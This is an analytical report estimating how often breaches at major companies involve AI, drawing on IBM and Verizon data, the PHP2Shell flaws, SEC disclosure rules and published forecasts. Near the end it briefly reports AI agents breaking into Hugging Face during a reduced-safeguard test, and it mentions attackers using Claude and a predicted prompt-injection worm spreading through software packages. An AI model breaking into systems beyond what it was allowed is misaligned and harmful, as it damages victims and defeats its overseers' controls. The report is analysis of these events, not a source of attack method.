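The named incidents are too few to show how often breaches involve AI. The most widely quoted figures come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* survey, which the research firm Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors and analyses. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) also found that attackers had used AI tools in 16% of the breaches studied. Both figures rose the following year. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) says that more than 20% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, and the legal blog Alston Privacy gives the exact figure as 21%.

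The breaches counted in the 21% figure roughly fit the definition of *AI system breached*. The one-in-four figure covers breaches in which the attacker used AI, which is one of the four ways to meet the definition of *any AI-related breach*.

### What IBM's survey measures

The 2026 survey covers 602 organisations in 17 industries and 16 countries, all of which suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The 21% is therefore a share of breached organisations, not of all companies. If 1,000 companies each have the 9% annual chance of a breach used earlier, about 90 will suffer one in a year. If 21% of those 90 report that the breach reached an AI system, that is about 19 companies, or a risk of about 1.9% a year per company.

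The figure is also a share of organisations, not of breaches. A company that had five breaches in a year could report an AI breach even if only one involved AI. Because large companies often suffer repeated incidents, AI's share of their breaches is probably lower than the share of companies that report an AI breach.

The sample leaves out the largest breaches. Those it includes compromised between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Ponemon also did not draw the organisations at random from a list of all victims, so the usual margins of error understate the uncertainty.

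The rise from 13% to 21% is too large to be sampling noise. With two random samples of 600, the standard error of the difference would be about two percentage points. But better detection could explain part of the rise. In 2025 another 8% of organisations said they did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI in this way. If all of them had suffered such a breach, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%.

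IBM reports a 56% increase in attackers' use of AI, which matches a move from 16% to 25%. However, it describes the 16% as a share of all breaches studied and the 25% as a share of malicious breaches, so the two figures may not be comparable. If, for illustration, a fifth of the 2025 breaches were accidents, the 16% would be equivalent to 20% of malicious breaches, and the increase would be 25% rather than 56%.

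If the victims IBM studied answered accurately, breaches of AI systems became more common. IBM studies about 600 victims every year, however many breaches there are in the world, so its figures measure AI's share of breaches rather than their number. That share rose from 13% to 21%. For it to rise that much without AI breaches becoming more frequent, total breaches would have to fall by 38% in a year, and nothing in Cyentia's long record of incidents suggests a fall like that.

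### How would a victim know?

A company can usually tell whether an intruder got into its chatbot, because it owns the chatbot and may keep logs of who used it. The causes were often ordinary. In the 2026 survey, 27% of AI breaches came through compromised plug-ins, applications or connections between programs, and another 27% through badly configured cloud systems. The person answering the survey decides whether to count these as breaches of AI or as ordinary breaches that happened to reach an AI system.

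Attackers' use of AI is much harder to establish. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) breaks down the AI-enabled attacks as 45% deepfake impersonation, 19% AI-enabled malware and 17% phishing. A victim may have a recording of a cloned voice that an expert can examine, but malicious code contains only hints of whether AI wrote it. Staff who were fooled by an ordinary impersonator may also prefer to blame a deepfake. Victims are just as likely to miss real uses of AI, because they have no reason to suspect it if the attacker used it only to choose targets or write code.

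Confirming that an attack used AI takes a lot of evidence, as an October 2026 attack on firewalls shows. The Israeli security company Dream recovered material from the attacker's systems and found Anthropic's Claude Code installed there, along with an AI-powered hacking platform set up to use two Chinese models. The layout and comments of nearly 40 scripts also looked machine-written, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Even so, Dream could say only that the attack appeared to be AI-assisted. Few of the victims in IBM's survey can have had such access to their attacker's systems.

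IBM's other widely quoted figure concerns shadow AI, AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the share of security incidents involving it more than doubled in a year, to 43%. Many of these incidents would not meet any of the five definitions. An employee who pastes source code into an unapproved chatbot has broken company policy and may have exposed a secret, but no intruder has gained access.

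### What Verizon attributes to AI

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches, compared with 602 victims in IBM's, and draws on investigators, police forces and insurers as well as Verizon's own cases. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that the share of breaches in Verizon's data that began with an exploited software flaw rose from 20% to 31% in a year. The share that began with stolen or misused credentials, previously the most common starting point, fell to 13%.

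The 31% counts every breach that began with a flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Some readers took it as a measure of AI's influence, as in Hackread's headline *AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches*. Verizon gives a more ordinary reason for companies' exposure, which is that they are falling behind on fixing flaws. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. The typical company had 50% more of these flaws to fix, and the median time to finish rose from 32 days to 43.

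Verizon's direct evidence on AI is data on attackers rather than breaches, drawn from 793 users whom Anthropic penalised for malicious activity with Claude. The median attacker sought help with 15 known techniques, and the median technique already appeared in 55 pieces of malware. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning that attackers did familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

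*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is Anthropic's own, slightly larger version of the study, covering 832 banned accounts. About two-thirds of these attackers used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of that rise. Anthropic included only accounts whose activity it could describe in detail, and the study does not establish how many of the attackers broke into anything.

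So Verizon's report neither confirms nor contradicts IBM's one in four. If most attackers used AI for routine preparation, it could have played a part in far more than a quarter of breaches without leaving a trace that victims would notice. Probably far fewer of those breaches would have failed without AI.

Both data sets are also old for this subject. Verizon's covers incidents up to October 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* (2026) notes that Verizon gathered the data before the release of Claude Mythos. IBM's ends in February 2026, so neither covers the agent intrusions of the summer of 2026.

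### What could raise or lower the rate

Companies are giving more AI systems access to their data, which creates more targets for attackers. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Each AI agent also needs its own account, which an attacker can take over. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the organisations surveyed were actively securing such non-human accounts, and that only 40% controlled access to their AI models and data. Of those that had suffered an AI breach, 92% lacked proper controls. IBM sells such controls, but the figure is believable because basic failures caused so many of the breaches.

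Attackers are also finding and using flaws faster. According to jcmunera's summary, attackers exploited 29% of the flaws added to the US government's list in 2025 before they were publicly disclosed. Even a company that installs every update on the day it is released is initially unprotected against these flaws. AI shortens the time attackers need to turn a known flaw into a working attack, while companies have been taking longer to install fixes.

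Defenders also use AI, and organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security found and contained breaches about 65 days faster than those that used none, according to Alston Privacy. But every organisation surveyed had suffered a breach, so the comparison can't show whether AI prevents breaches. Companies with large security budgets may also be both quicker to respond and more likely to buy AI.

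AI could prevent more breaches by finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them, but so far companies have mostly used it for other tasks. Half of the organisations in IBM's survey had agents hunting for threats or responding to them, while only 18% used agents to scan for flaws and manage them. Companies will also need to install the patches for any flaws found, and Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) advises them to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds more flaws.

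### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that they had been in the code for more than a decade. An outside audit flagged one of them in 2024, but PHP's small security team could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, and nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a full takeover. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that work on a fix stalled and restarted repeatedly over months.

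Researchers working with AI turned the two-year-old bug into working attacks in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. This removed the reason for waiting, and the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, then spent weeks arranging for the largest web hosts to receive fixes before the public did. Details leaked and forced a rushed early release, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). The fixes came out on 21 October, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution.

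OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). That fits the public record, but attackers followed soon after. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest known attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Whittaker suggests that these attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws on their own.

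The feared mass break-ins had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses, but no publicly known successful attack on a real organisation. The confirmed successes were against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made vulnerable. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked a breach at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the link because it could not confirm how the intruder got in.

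Two days later, it emerged that the attack Dream investigated had taken place on 25 October, the day before the reassuring reports. The attacker, whom Dream suspected of links to China, found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed them to 240 suitable targets and took full control of 25 servers. Three of these servers were in an environment affiliated with the US government.

From 30 October, attackers also used PHP2Shell against Check Point security gateways whose owners had not installed the fixes. They began with Israeli organisations, destroying data in some cases, and from 2 November attacked organisations worldwide, according to Jones (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways*. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened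 the same route. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

The known damage is small for flaws in software this common. Twenty-five servers is far below the threshold of 100 organisations used earlier for attacks through shared suppliers, although the Check Point campaign has no published total. Whittaker attributes the limited damage to early fixes at large hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. The danger continued after October, however. At the median pace Verizon found for 2025, half of companies would still have been exposed on 3 December, 43 days after the release. Most companies probably moved faster, given the publicity.

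None of this adds a confirmed case of *any AI-related breach*. The attacker in Dream's case used AI, but no victim is publicly known to be a major company. The Check Point attacks would count only if someone showed that those attackers also used AI. Researchers' use of AI to discover the flaws doesn't qualify, because the definition concerns AI's part in the breach.

For a two-year forecast, timing matters more than whether AI ultimately helps attackers or defenders more. Each flaw that AI helps to fix is eventually gone for good, which should lower the breach rate in the long run. In the meantime, publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and companies that are slow to install it stay exposed for weeks or months. AI is likely to find many old flaws in 2027 and 2028, so the short-term harm may outweigh the lasting benefit until companies install fixes much faster.

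### A range for AI's share

The estimates below are shares of breaches at major companies in the two years to December 2028. A breach counts as involving AI if a competent investigation would find evidence that it did, whether or not anyone publishes that evidence.

| Definition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI-related breach | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI system breached | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |

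The low value for *any AI-related breach* includes only deepfakes, assuming that no other AI-enabled attack leaves usable evidence. Deepfakes made up 45% of the AI-enabled attacks in IBM's survey, or about 11% of malicious breaches, and the low value is half that share, to allow for victims wrongly identifying half of them. The middle value starts from IBM's figure of 25% for all AI-enabled attacks, reduced by a third to 17% because some victims were guessing, plus a few points for breaches in which AI was only the target or the entry point.

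The high value uses IBM's figures without adjustment and an assumed further year of growth in attackers' use of AI, from 25% to 39%. If 21% of breaches reach an AI system, and this is independent of whether the attacker used AI, the share that involves AI in at least one of these ways is 1 − 0.61 × 0.79, or about 52%. The true share could be higher if nearly every attacker comes to use AI for something.

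The low value for *AI system breached* comes from the public record, where the two clearest cases are Amazon Q and Claude Mythos, from 2025 and 2026. At the rate Cyentia measured, about 245 Fortune 1000 companies have a public incident each year, or 490 over two years. If between half and all of those incidents are breaches, two cases are 0.4% to 0.8% of the breaches. The comparison is rough because many major companies are not in the Fortune 1000 and the list of AI cases is certainly incomplete.

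The high value uses IBM's 21%. Taken literally, that figure would mean about 50 breached AI systems a year in the Fortune 1000 alone, so either companies disclose almost none of them or many respondents counted minor events. The high value includes no further growth because the 21% counts organisations, and so already overstates the share of breaches that involve AI.

The middle value of 5% assumes that many of the incidents were minor. In IBM's 2025 survey, 60% of AI-related incidents led to compromised data, and applying that to the 21% gives about 13%. The further reduction from 13% to 5% is a judgement that allows for companies with several breaches and for ordinary cloud break-ins that respondents labelled as AI. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

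## Which breaches become public

The shares in the last table include breaches whose AI element nobody ever publishes. A forecast can only come true in public, and a breach has to pass four filters before anyone can count it. Somebody detects the breach, somebody discloses it, the published account names AI's part in it, and all of this happens before the forecast's deadline. So

public rate = true rate × P(detected) × P(disclosed) × P(AI named) × P(in time),

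where each probability applies only to the breaches that passed the filters before it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that major companies suffer 80 AI-related breaches in two years. Someone detects 80% of them, 40% of those become public, 30% of those are reported as involving AI, and 80% of those reports appear before the deadline. The product is about 7.7%, so the public would learn of about six of the 80 breaches in time, and the forecast needs only one.

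The filters matter far more for rare events. If the expected number of true cases in two years is two, the chance that at least one occurs is 86% (assuming independence), but the chance that the public learns of one in time is 14%.

Anyone using the formula has to check which filters a rate already reflects. Cyentia's incidents are all public, so applying the first two filters, detection and disclosure, to its rates would count them twice. The companies in IBM's survey had detected their breaches but may not have disclosed them, so a rate based on their answers still needs the disclosure filter.

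### How long detection takes

Google's security firm Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 had gone unnoticed for a median of 11 days, down from 416 in 2011. Part of the fall is due to ransomware, because extortionists announce themselves. The median was five days when the attacker told the victim and 26 when another outsider did, such as the police. Attackers or other outsiders alerted 57% of the victims.

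IBM's 2025 survey gives a much longer time, an average of about 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. A few very long intrusions raise an average but hardly affect a median, and the two companies also studied different victims. Both figures exclude undiscovered breaches. Some victims of Anthropic's models, for example, learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic told them.

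### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

OpenAI detected an intrusion in early 2023, but the public did not hear of it until *The New York Times* reported it on 4 July 2024. A hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details of its AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

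OpenAI's executives told staff about the theft at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a national security threat and did not tell the FBI.

Some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner called the dismissal politically motivated and mentioned the intrusion on a podcast shortly before the newspaper's report. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his security concerns,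 disputed his description of the incident, and said it had dealt with the matter before he joined.

Like the Cathedral intrusion, this one does not meet the definition of *AI system breached*. It fits *any AI-related breach* only if stealing AI designs makes AI the target, which is debatable.

OpenAI was probably not legally required to announce the theft, because the hacker had taken no customer data and the company had no public shareholders. People who knew about the theft talked to a reporter, and the public found out at least 14 months after OpenAI told its staff. Similar thefts at other private AI developers could still be secret.

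### The American rule for listed companies

Listed companies have less freedom to stay silent. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule adding Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which companies use to report important news between regular reports. A company that decides a cybersecurity incident is material must file the form within four business days, describing the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The rule took effect on 18 December 2023 for larger companies and on 15 June 2024 for smaller ones, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents* by the data company sec-api.io.

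An incident is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor, and the test is not purely financial. Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, told companies in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* to also weigh harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations.

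The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. It must decide "without unreasonable delay", which leaves some room for judgement. Most filers have been quick. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year, found a median of 4.5 business days from detection to filing.

The US Attorney General can postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T filed on 12 July. The software company F5 discovered in August 2025 that government-backed hackers had stolen some of its source code, and it filed on 15 October after a similar delay. If a foreign government stole a listed developer's model weights, the developer would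 have a strong case for a delay.

A company can also report an attack without disclosing that data was stolen. In January 2021, before the rule existed, the bank Flagstar reported a cyberattack and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer information. According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, Social Security numbers and account balances. It corrected the filing about two weeks later and in 2024 paid a $3.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

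### How many companies have filed

At first, many companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they did not consider material, or whose materiality they had not yet judged. In a statement on 21 May 2024, Gerding encouraged them to report such incidents under another heading, for example Item 8.01, which covers voluntary announcements. The statement had no legal force, but companies followed it.

Debevoise counted 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 by February 2025, 17 before the statement and nine after. *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, edgar.tools' dated list of every such filing up to 15 June 2026, gives the same split. Another sec-api.io page, *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*, extends the record to 18 August 2026.

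| Period | Companies filing under Item 1.05 for the first time | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 to 20 May 2024 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 21 May to 31 December 2024 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 1 January to 18 August 2026 | 14 | 1.8 |

These counts conflict with those on the website compliancehub.wiki, which reports that Debevoise's tracker, as updated on 21 May 2026, showed 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 voluntary filers since the rule began. The dated list has 47 companies under Item 1.05 by then, 30 of them since Gerding's statement, so the figure of 29 probably covers only the period from May 2024. The 50 voluntary filers also fit that reading, because SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five financial trade associations, gives about 50 voluntary filings since the statement.

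Filings under Item 1.05 slowed after the May 2024 statement mostly because companies filed under Item 8.01 instead. Before the statement, 17 companies filed under Item 1.05 and six under Item 8.01, a total of 23 in about five months. From then until the end of the year, nine filed under Item 1.05 and 28 under Item 8.01. Three companies used both, so the total was 34 in about seven months. The combined rate was between four and five companies a month in both periods.

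The filings that remained under Item 1.05 were also more serious. Two of the first 17 companies identified a material impact in their initial filing, compared with five of the next nine. The drop in Item 1.05 filings did not mean there were fewer serious breaches.

Tracking one incident across filing headings is easy to get wrong. The medical-device maker Stryker announced an attack under Item 8.01 on 11 March 2026, then declared it material on 9 April in an amendment filed under Item 1.05. sec-api.io's guide to the rule says no Item 1.05 filing followed, although the site's own list of incidents includes it.

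From March to mid-August 2026, 13 companies reported material incidents. About five of them had revenue above $1 billion: Amgen, Stryker, West Pharmaceutical Services, AdaptHealth and Navient. At that pace, roughly 11 companies of that size would report a material incident each year, compared with about 245 Fortune 1000 companies that have some public incident each year at Cyentia's rate. An estimate for a *material* AI breach should start from the smaller number.

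### Attempts to repeal the rule

Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the rule in 2023. According to DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025), Uyeda argued that disclosure rules should not rank cybersecurity above other risks that may matter more to investors. In May 2025 the five trade associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, and they repeated the request in April 2026.

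The banking associations argue that the SEC's four-day disclosure deadline is too short, because a company may have to publish while the attacker is still inside its systems. Criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay. Banks must also file confidential reports under at least ten other federal requirements, which the associations consider a better way to coordinate a defence. In June, Pape (2026) reported in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that the associations were also asking Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of threat information.

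The associations also cite the voluntary filings as proof that companies would disclose incidents without Item 1.05, but this argument is weaker. A company that files voluntarily today knows it must soon decide whether the incident is material, and announcing early helps protect it from accusations of hiding something. Without the deadline, some of those companies would probably wait longer or stay silent.

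The SEC's current leadership is sympathetic to the critics. Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) noted that the chairman, Paul Atkins, doubted the rule was useful or necessary, and predicted that the SEC would revise it or give it less attention. The agency dropped its case against SolarWinds in November 2025, but lawyers still expected scrutiny of companies' cybersecurity disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC*.

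The rule appears to remain in force as of early December 2026, with no formal proposal to repeal it. The agency is revising its disclosure requirements piece by piece. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes the SEC's proposal of 13 November, which concerned executive pay. Repeal would normally require a proposal, a public comment period and a vote, so the rule will probably cover at least part of the two years to December 2028. After a repeal, companies could still report material breaches, but they would have no fixed deadline.

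### Other duties to report

Most other reporting laws protect people whose personal data a company has lost, or inform a regulator in confidence.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Loss of residents' personal data | Typically 30 to 90 days | Letters to the people affected; some states publish the notices |
| GDPR (EU) | A personal data breach that poses a risk to people | 72 hours to the regulator | Notices to the people affected if the risk to them is high |
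| NIS2 (EU) | A significant incident at an organisation in an important sector | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Usually nothing |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the voluntary code of practice | Usually nothing |
| SB 53 (California) | A "critical safety incident" at a frontier AI developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
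| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | A similar list of incidents | 72 hours | Annual reports from a state office |

The source for the state deadlines is the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). State laws make many breaches public because a company that must notify thousands of customers can hardly keep the breach secret. They don't require a company to disclose a theft of source code, research or model weights if the stolen files contain no personal data.

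Unlike California's law, the EU's code of practice for AI developers covers stolen weights even if nobody is hurt. But the report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, which has no general duty to publish it. A regulator may therefore know of an AI breach for months without the public knowing. It may also announce an AI breach without naming the company, as Spain's data protection agency did in September 2026.

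### How many breaches companies withhold

Researchers cannot count secret breaches directly, so they study those that were later exposed. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, but by about 3.6% in the month outsiders discovered a withheld one. The researchers concluded that managers withhold the more severe attacks. From the price movements, they estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

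Investors may have been partly punishing concealment when share prices fell further, and if so, the hidden attacks were less severe than the size of the fall implies. The data also predate the SEC's rule. The 40% figure is the level of suspicion at which managers disclose an attack, not the share of attacks they disclose.

The FBI spent seven months secretly inside the network of Hive, a ransomware group, and obtained something close to a full list of its victims. In January 2023 it announced that only about 20% of them had reported the attack to law enforcement. The share may be higher among large companies, since Hive also attacked schools, hospitals and small firms. A victim that doesn't go to the police may still have to notify its customers.

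Surveys of staff suggest that secrecy is common. In a 2023 survey by the security company Bitdefender, 42% of IT and security professionals said that someone had told them to keep a breach confidential when they knew they should report it, and 30% said they had kept one confidential. These percentages count respondents, each of whom may have had in mind one case out of many, so they don't show what share of breaches is kept secret.

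The 40% disclosure rate in the worked example is therefore only a rough middle value. The rate is probably well above half for thefts of customers' data from large American companies, because the law requires notices and lawyers look for them. It is probably much lower for thefts of code, designs or weights from private developers, and the OpenAI intrusion is the only evidence that some of these thefts eventually become public.

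### Whether the account names AI

Even a company that discloses a breach quickly may not mention AI. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly under the new rule but gave little more than the minimum detail. Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, point out that companies often scatter the details they disclose through long documents full of legal language. sec-api.io summarizes the reports of the 31 companies that disclosed incidents between March and mid-August 2026, and only one summary mentions AI.

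On 5 May 2026, a small Pennsylvania bank owned by CB Financial Services found that someone, presumably an employee, had put customers' names, birth dates and social security numbers into an AI application the bank had not approved. CB decided two days later that the incident was material and filed on 11 May. Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first Item 1.05 filing triggered by unauthorised use of AI.

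The case does not count as a *material AI breach*, because CB is far too small to be a major company and nobody is known to have broken in. But it shows how low the threshold for materiality can be. CB judged the incident material solely because of the amount and sensitivity of the data, even though it expected no material effect on its finances and reported no disruption. A large company whose chatbot leaked millions of customers' records could easily reach the same conclusion.

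AI's role in a breach is easier to miss when the AI belongs to a supplier. In June 2026, the communications company 8x8 reported that an intruder had taken customer information through a connection between its Salesforce records and Klue Labs, a supplier. Klue markets its research software as AI-powered, so the case resembles the Drift thefts, but sec-api.io's summary of the filing does not mention AI. 8x8 is not a major company, since its revenue is below $1 billion. If a larger customer made the same disclosure, a forecaster would have to decide whether Klue's software counts as AI.

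The third filter can also lead to overcounting, because developers and security companies have commercial reasons to publicise AI's role. Some of the breaches that the public counts as AI-related may not be.

### The deadline

If breaches occur at a steady rate and each takes L months to become public, the share of breaches in a two-year period that become public before it ends is 1 − L/24. With a lag of four days, like MOVEit's, almost all of them do. With a lag of five months the share is 79%, close to the 80% in the worked example. It falls to 38% at 15 months, roughly the lag in the OpenAI case, and to 4% at the 23 months that SolarWinds may have taken.

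A forecast that counts breaches by publication date alone avoids most of this loss. It still misses breaches from the last months of the period that are published too late, but it includes older breaches published during the period. If the rate is steady, the two effects cancel and the fourth probability is 1. Such a forecast made in January 2024 could have counted the OpenAI intrusion, which happened in 2023.

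If breaches are becoming more common, the new ones still hidden at the end of the two years outnumber the older ones that surface during that time. With a lag of six months and a rate that doubles every year, the number that become public in the two years is about 71% of the number that occur. The lag also makes lists such as Cyentia's least complete for the most recent months.

### How a new law raises the apparent rate

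A reporting law can multiply the number of known breaches even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change. The UK's data protection regulator received 3,311 reports of personal data breaches in the year to March 2018. The GDPR made reporting compulsory in May 2018, and the regulator received 13,840 reports in the following year, though the number of actual breaches is unlikely to have quadrupled.

The law raises only the second probability in the formula. Suppose a certain kind of breach happens once every two years on average, and companies disclose 20% of them. The chance that the public learns of at least one in two years is about 18%. If a new law raises disclosure to 60%, that chance rises to 45%. Someone who forecast such a breach just before the law took effect would then look more perceptive than they were.

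The new AI laws will have a smaller effect on the public count in 2027 and 2028, because the reports they require mostly stay with regulators. California's first summary could report a serious incident at a frontier developer without naming the developer, the model or the date. Anthropic's stock-market listing may have a larger effect, because an intrusion like the one OpenAI kept quiet in 2023 would at least force Anthropic's lawyers to decide whether to disclose it in a public filing.

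## Published predictions of AI breaches, and how reliable security predictions have been

Most published predictions of AI breaches give a deadline but no probability, and some are so vague that no outcome could prove them wrong. Loose wording can make a forecaster look perceptive, and so can a new law that requires companies to report breaches.

### Predictions about AI agents

In late 2025, Forrester made one of the easier predictions to check: that a company's own AI agents would cause a public breach in 2026 "and lead to employee dismissals". It gave no probability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* quotes the analyst Paddy Harrington, who thought such dismissals would be unfair because these breaches come from "a cascade of failures" rather than one person's mistake.

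With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no well-documented incident clearly fits Forrester's prediction. The best candidate is the public breach of Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI's agents caused. But OpenAI was testing those agents, and Forrester meant companies that build agents into their daily work, especially with customers. The Pennsylvania bank incident is a weaker candidate because a person put the customer data into an unapproved AI application.

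The clause about dismissals is harder to score. Companies rarely announce why they dismissed someone, so people could be dismissed over a breach without the public finding out. The clause also makes the whole prediction less likely to come true, although the extra detail may make it sound more convincing. For example, using invented figures, if the chance of a breach is 50% and the chance of dismissals if a breach happens is 40%, the chance of both is 20%.

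The research firm Gartner (2024) set a later deadline, predicting in October 2024 that by 2028 "25% of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI agent abuse", by outsiders or malicious employees. The 25% is a share of breaches, not a probability, and Gartner did not say how confident it was. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. Nobody keeps the full list of enterprise breaches needed to calculate the share.

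Gartner has also changed the wording. In June 2026, it applied the same 25% to breaches that "will vector through agent-based attack surfaces" because companies manage their agents' accounts and permissions poorly (Gartner, 2026). A break-in to an ordinary server by a criminal's agent might count under the 2024 wording but not under the new one, because the victim's own agents played no part.

Cyentia's rates suggest roughly 120 to 245 public breaches a year at Fortune 1000 companies, so Gartner's 25% share would mean about 30 to 60 agent-related breaches a year at those companies alone. Public records for major companies worldwide show only a handful of possible cases in 2025 and 2026 combined, and most are open to dispute. The forecast could still come true, but the public count would have to grow at least tenfold, unless Gartner relied on surveys that include unpublished breaches.

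In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028, 25% of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025. The 2025 figure makes this forecast easier to score, if Gartner measures the same thing again. However, a minor security incident is not necessarily a breach.

Experian, a credit bureau that also helps companies respond to breaches, predicted that in 2026 crime using AI agents "may overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches", according to Carrier Management, an insurance publication. Because of the word "may", no outcome can prove the prediction wrong.

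Without that word, the prediction would almost certainly fail. In Verizon's latest data, which end in October 2025, software flaws were the most common way into a company, and few of the breaches made public in 2026 involved agents. The two causes also overlap, since an agent that logs in with a password somebody left exposed exploits human error.

In May 2025, Axios' *Mandiant founder warns of AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicted an attack using AI agents was a year away. He expected criminals rather than a government to carry it out, using a less controlled model than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. He also thought investigators might never know AI was responsible.

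Mandia was right about the timing, since Anthropic disclosed both the extortion campaign and the espionage campaign of 2025 within about six months. A criminal ran the first, as he had expected, but Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-backed group for the second. He was wrong about the model and about detection, because both campaigns used Claude and Anthropic noticed both. Criminals may also have used other models in attacks that nobody recognised as AI, but his prediction can't be checked against those.

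On 8 January 2026, Willison (2026) predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that coding agents would cause a "Challenger disaster" within a year. The name refers to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after NASA had grown used to a known fault. Programmers similarly let coding agents do almost anything on their computers, and worry less each time nothing goes wrong. Willison's worst case was a worm, a prompt injection that spreads by adding itself to software packages that other people install.

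None of the best-documented incidents of 2026 closely matches this prediction. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test with reduced safeguards, not because a programmer had trusted a coding agent too much. Willison gave no probability but acknowledged his poor record, writing that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack and "every six months it doesn't happen".

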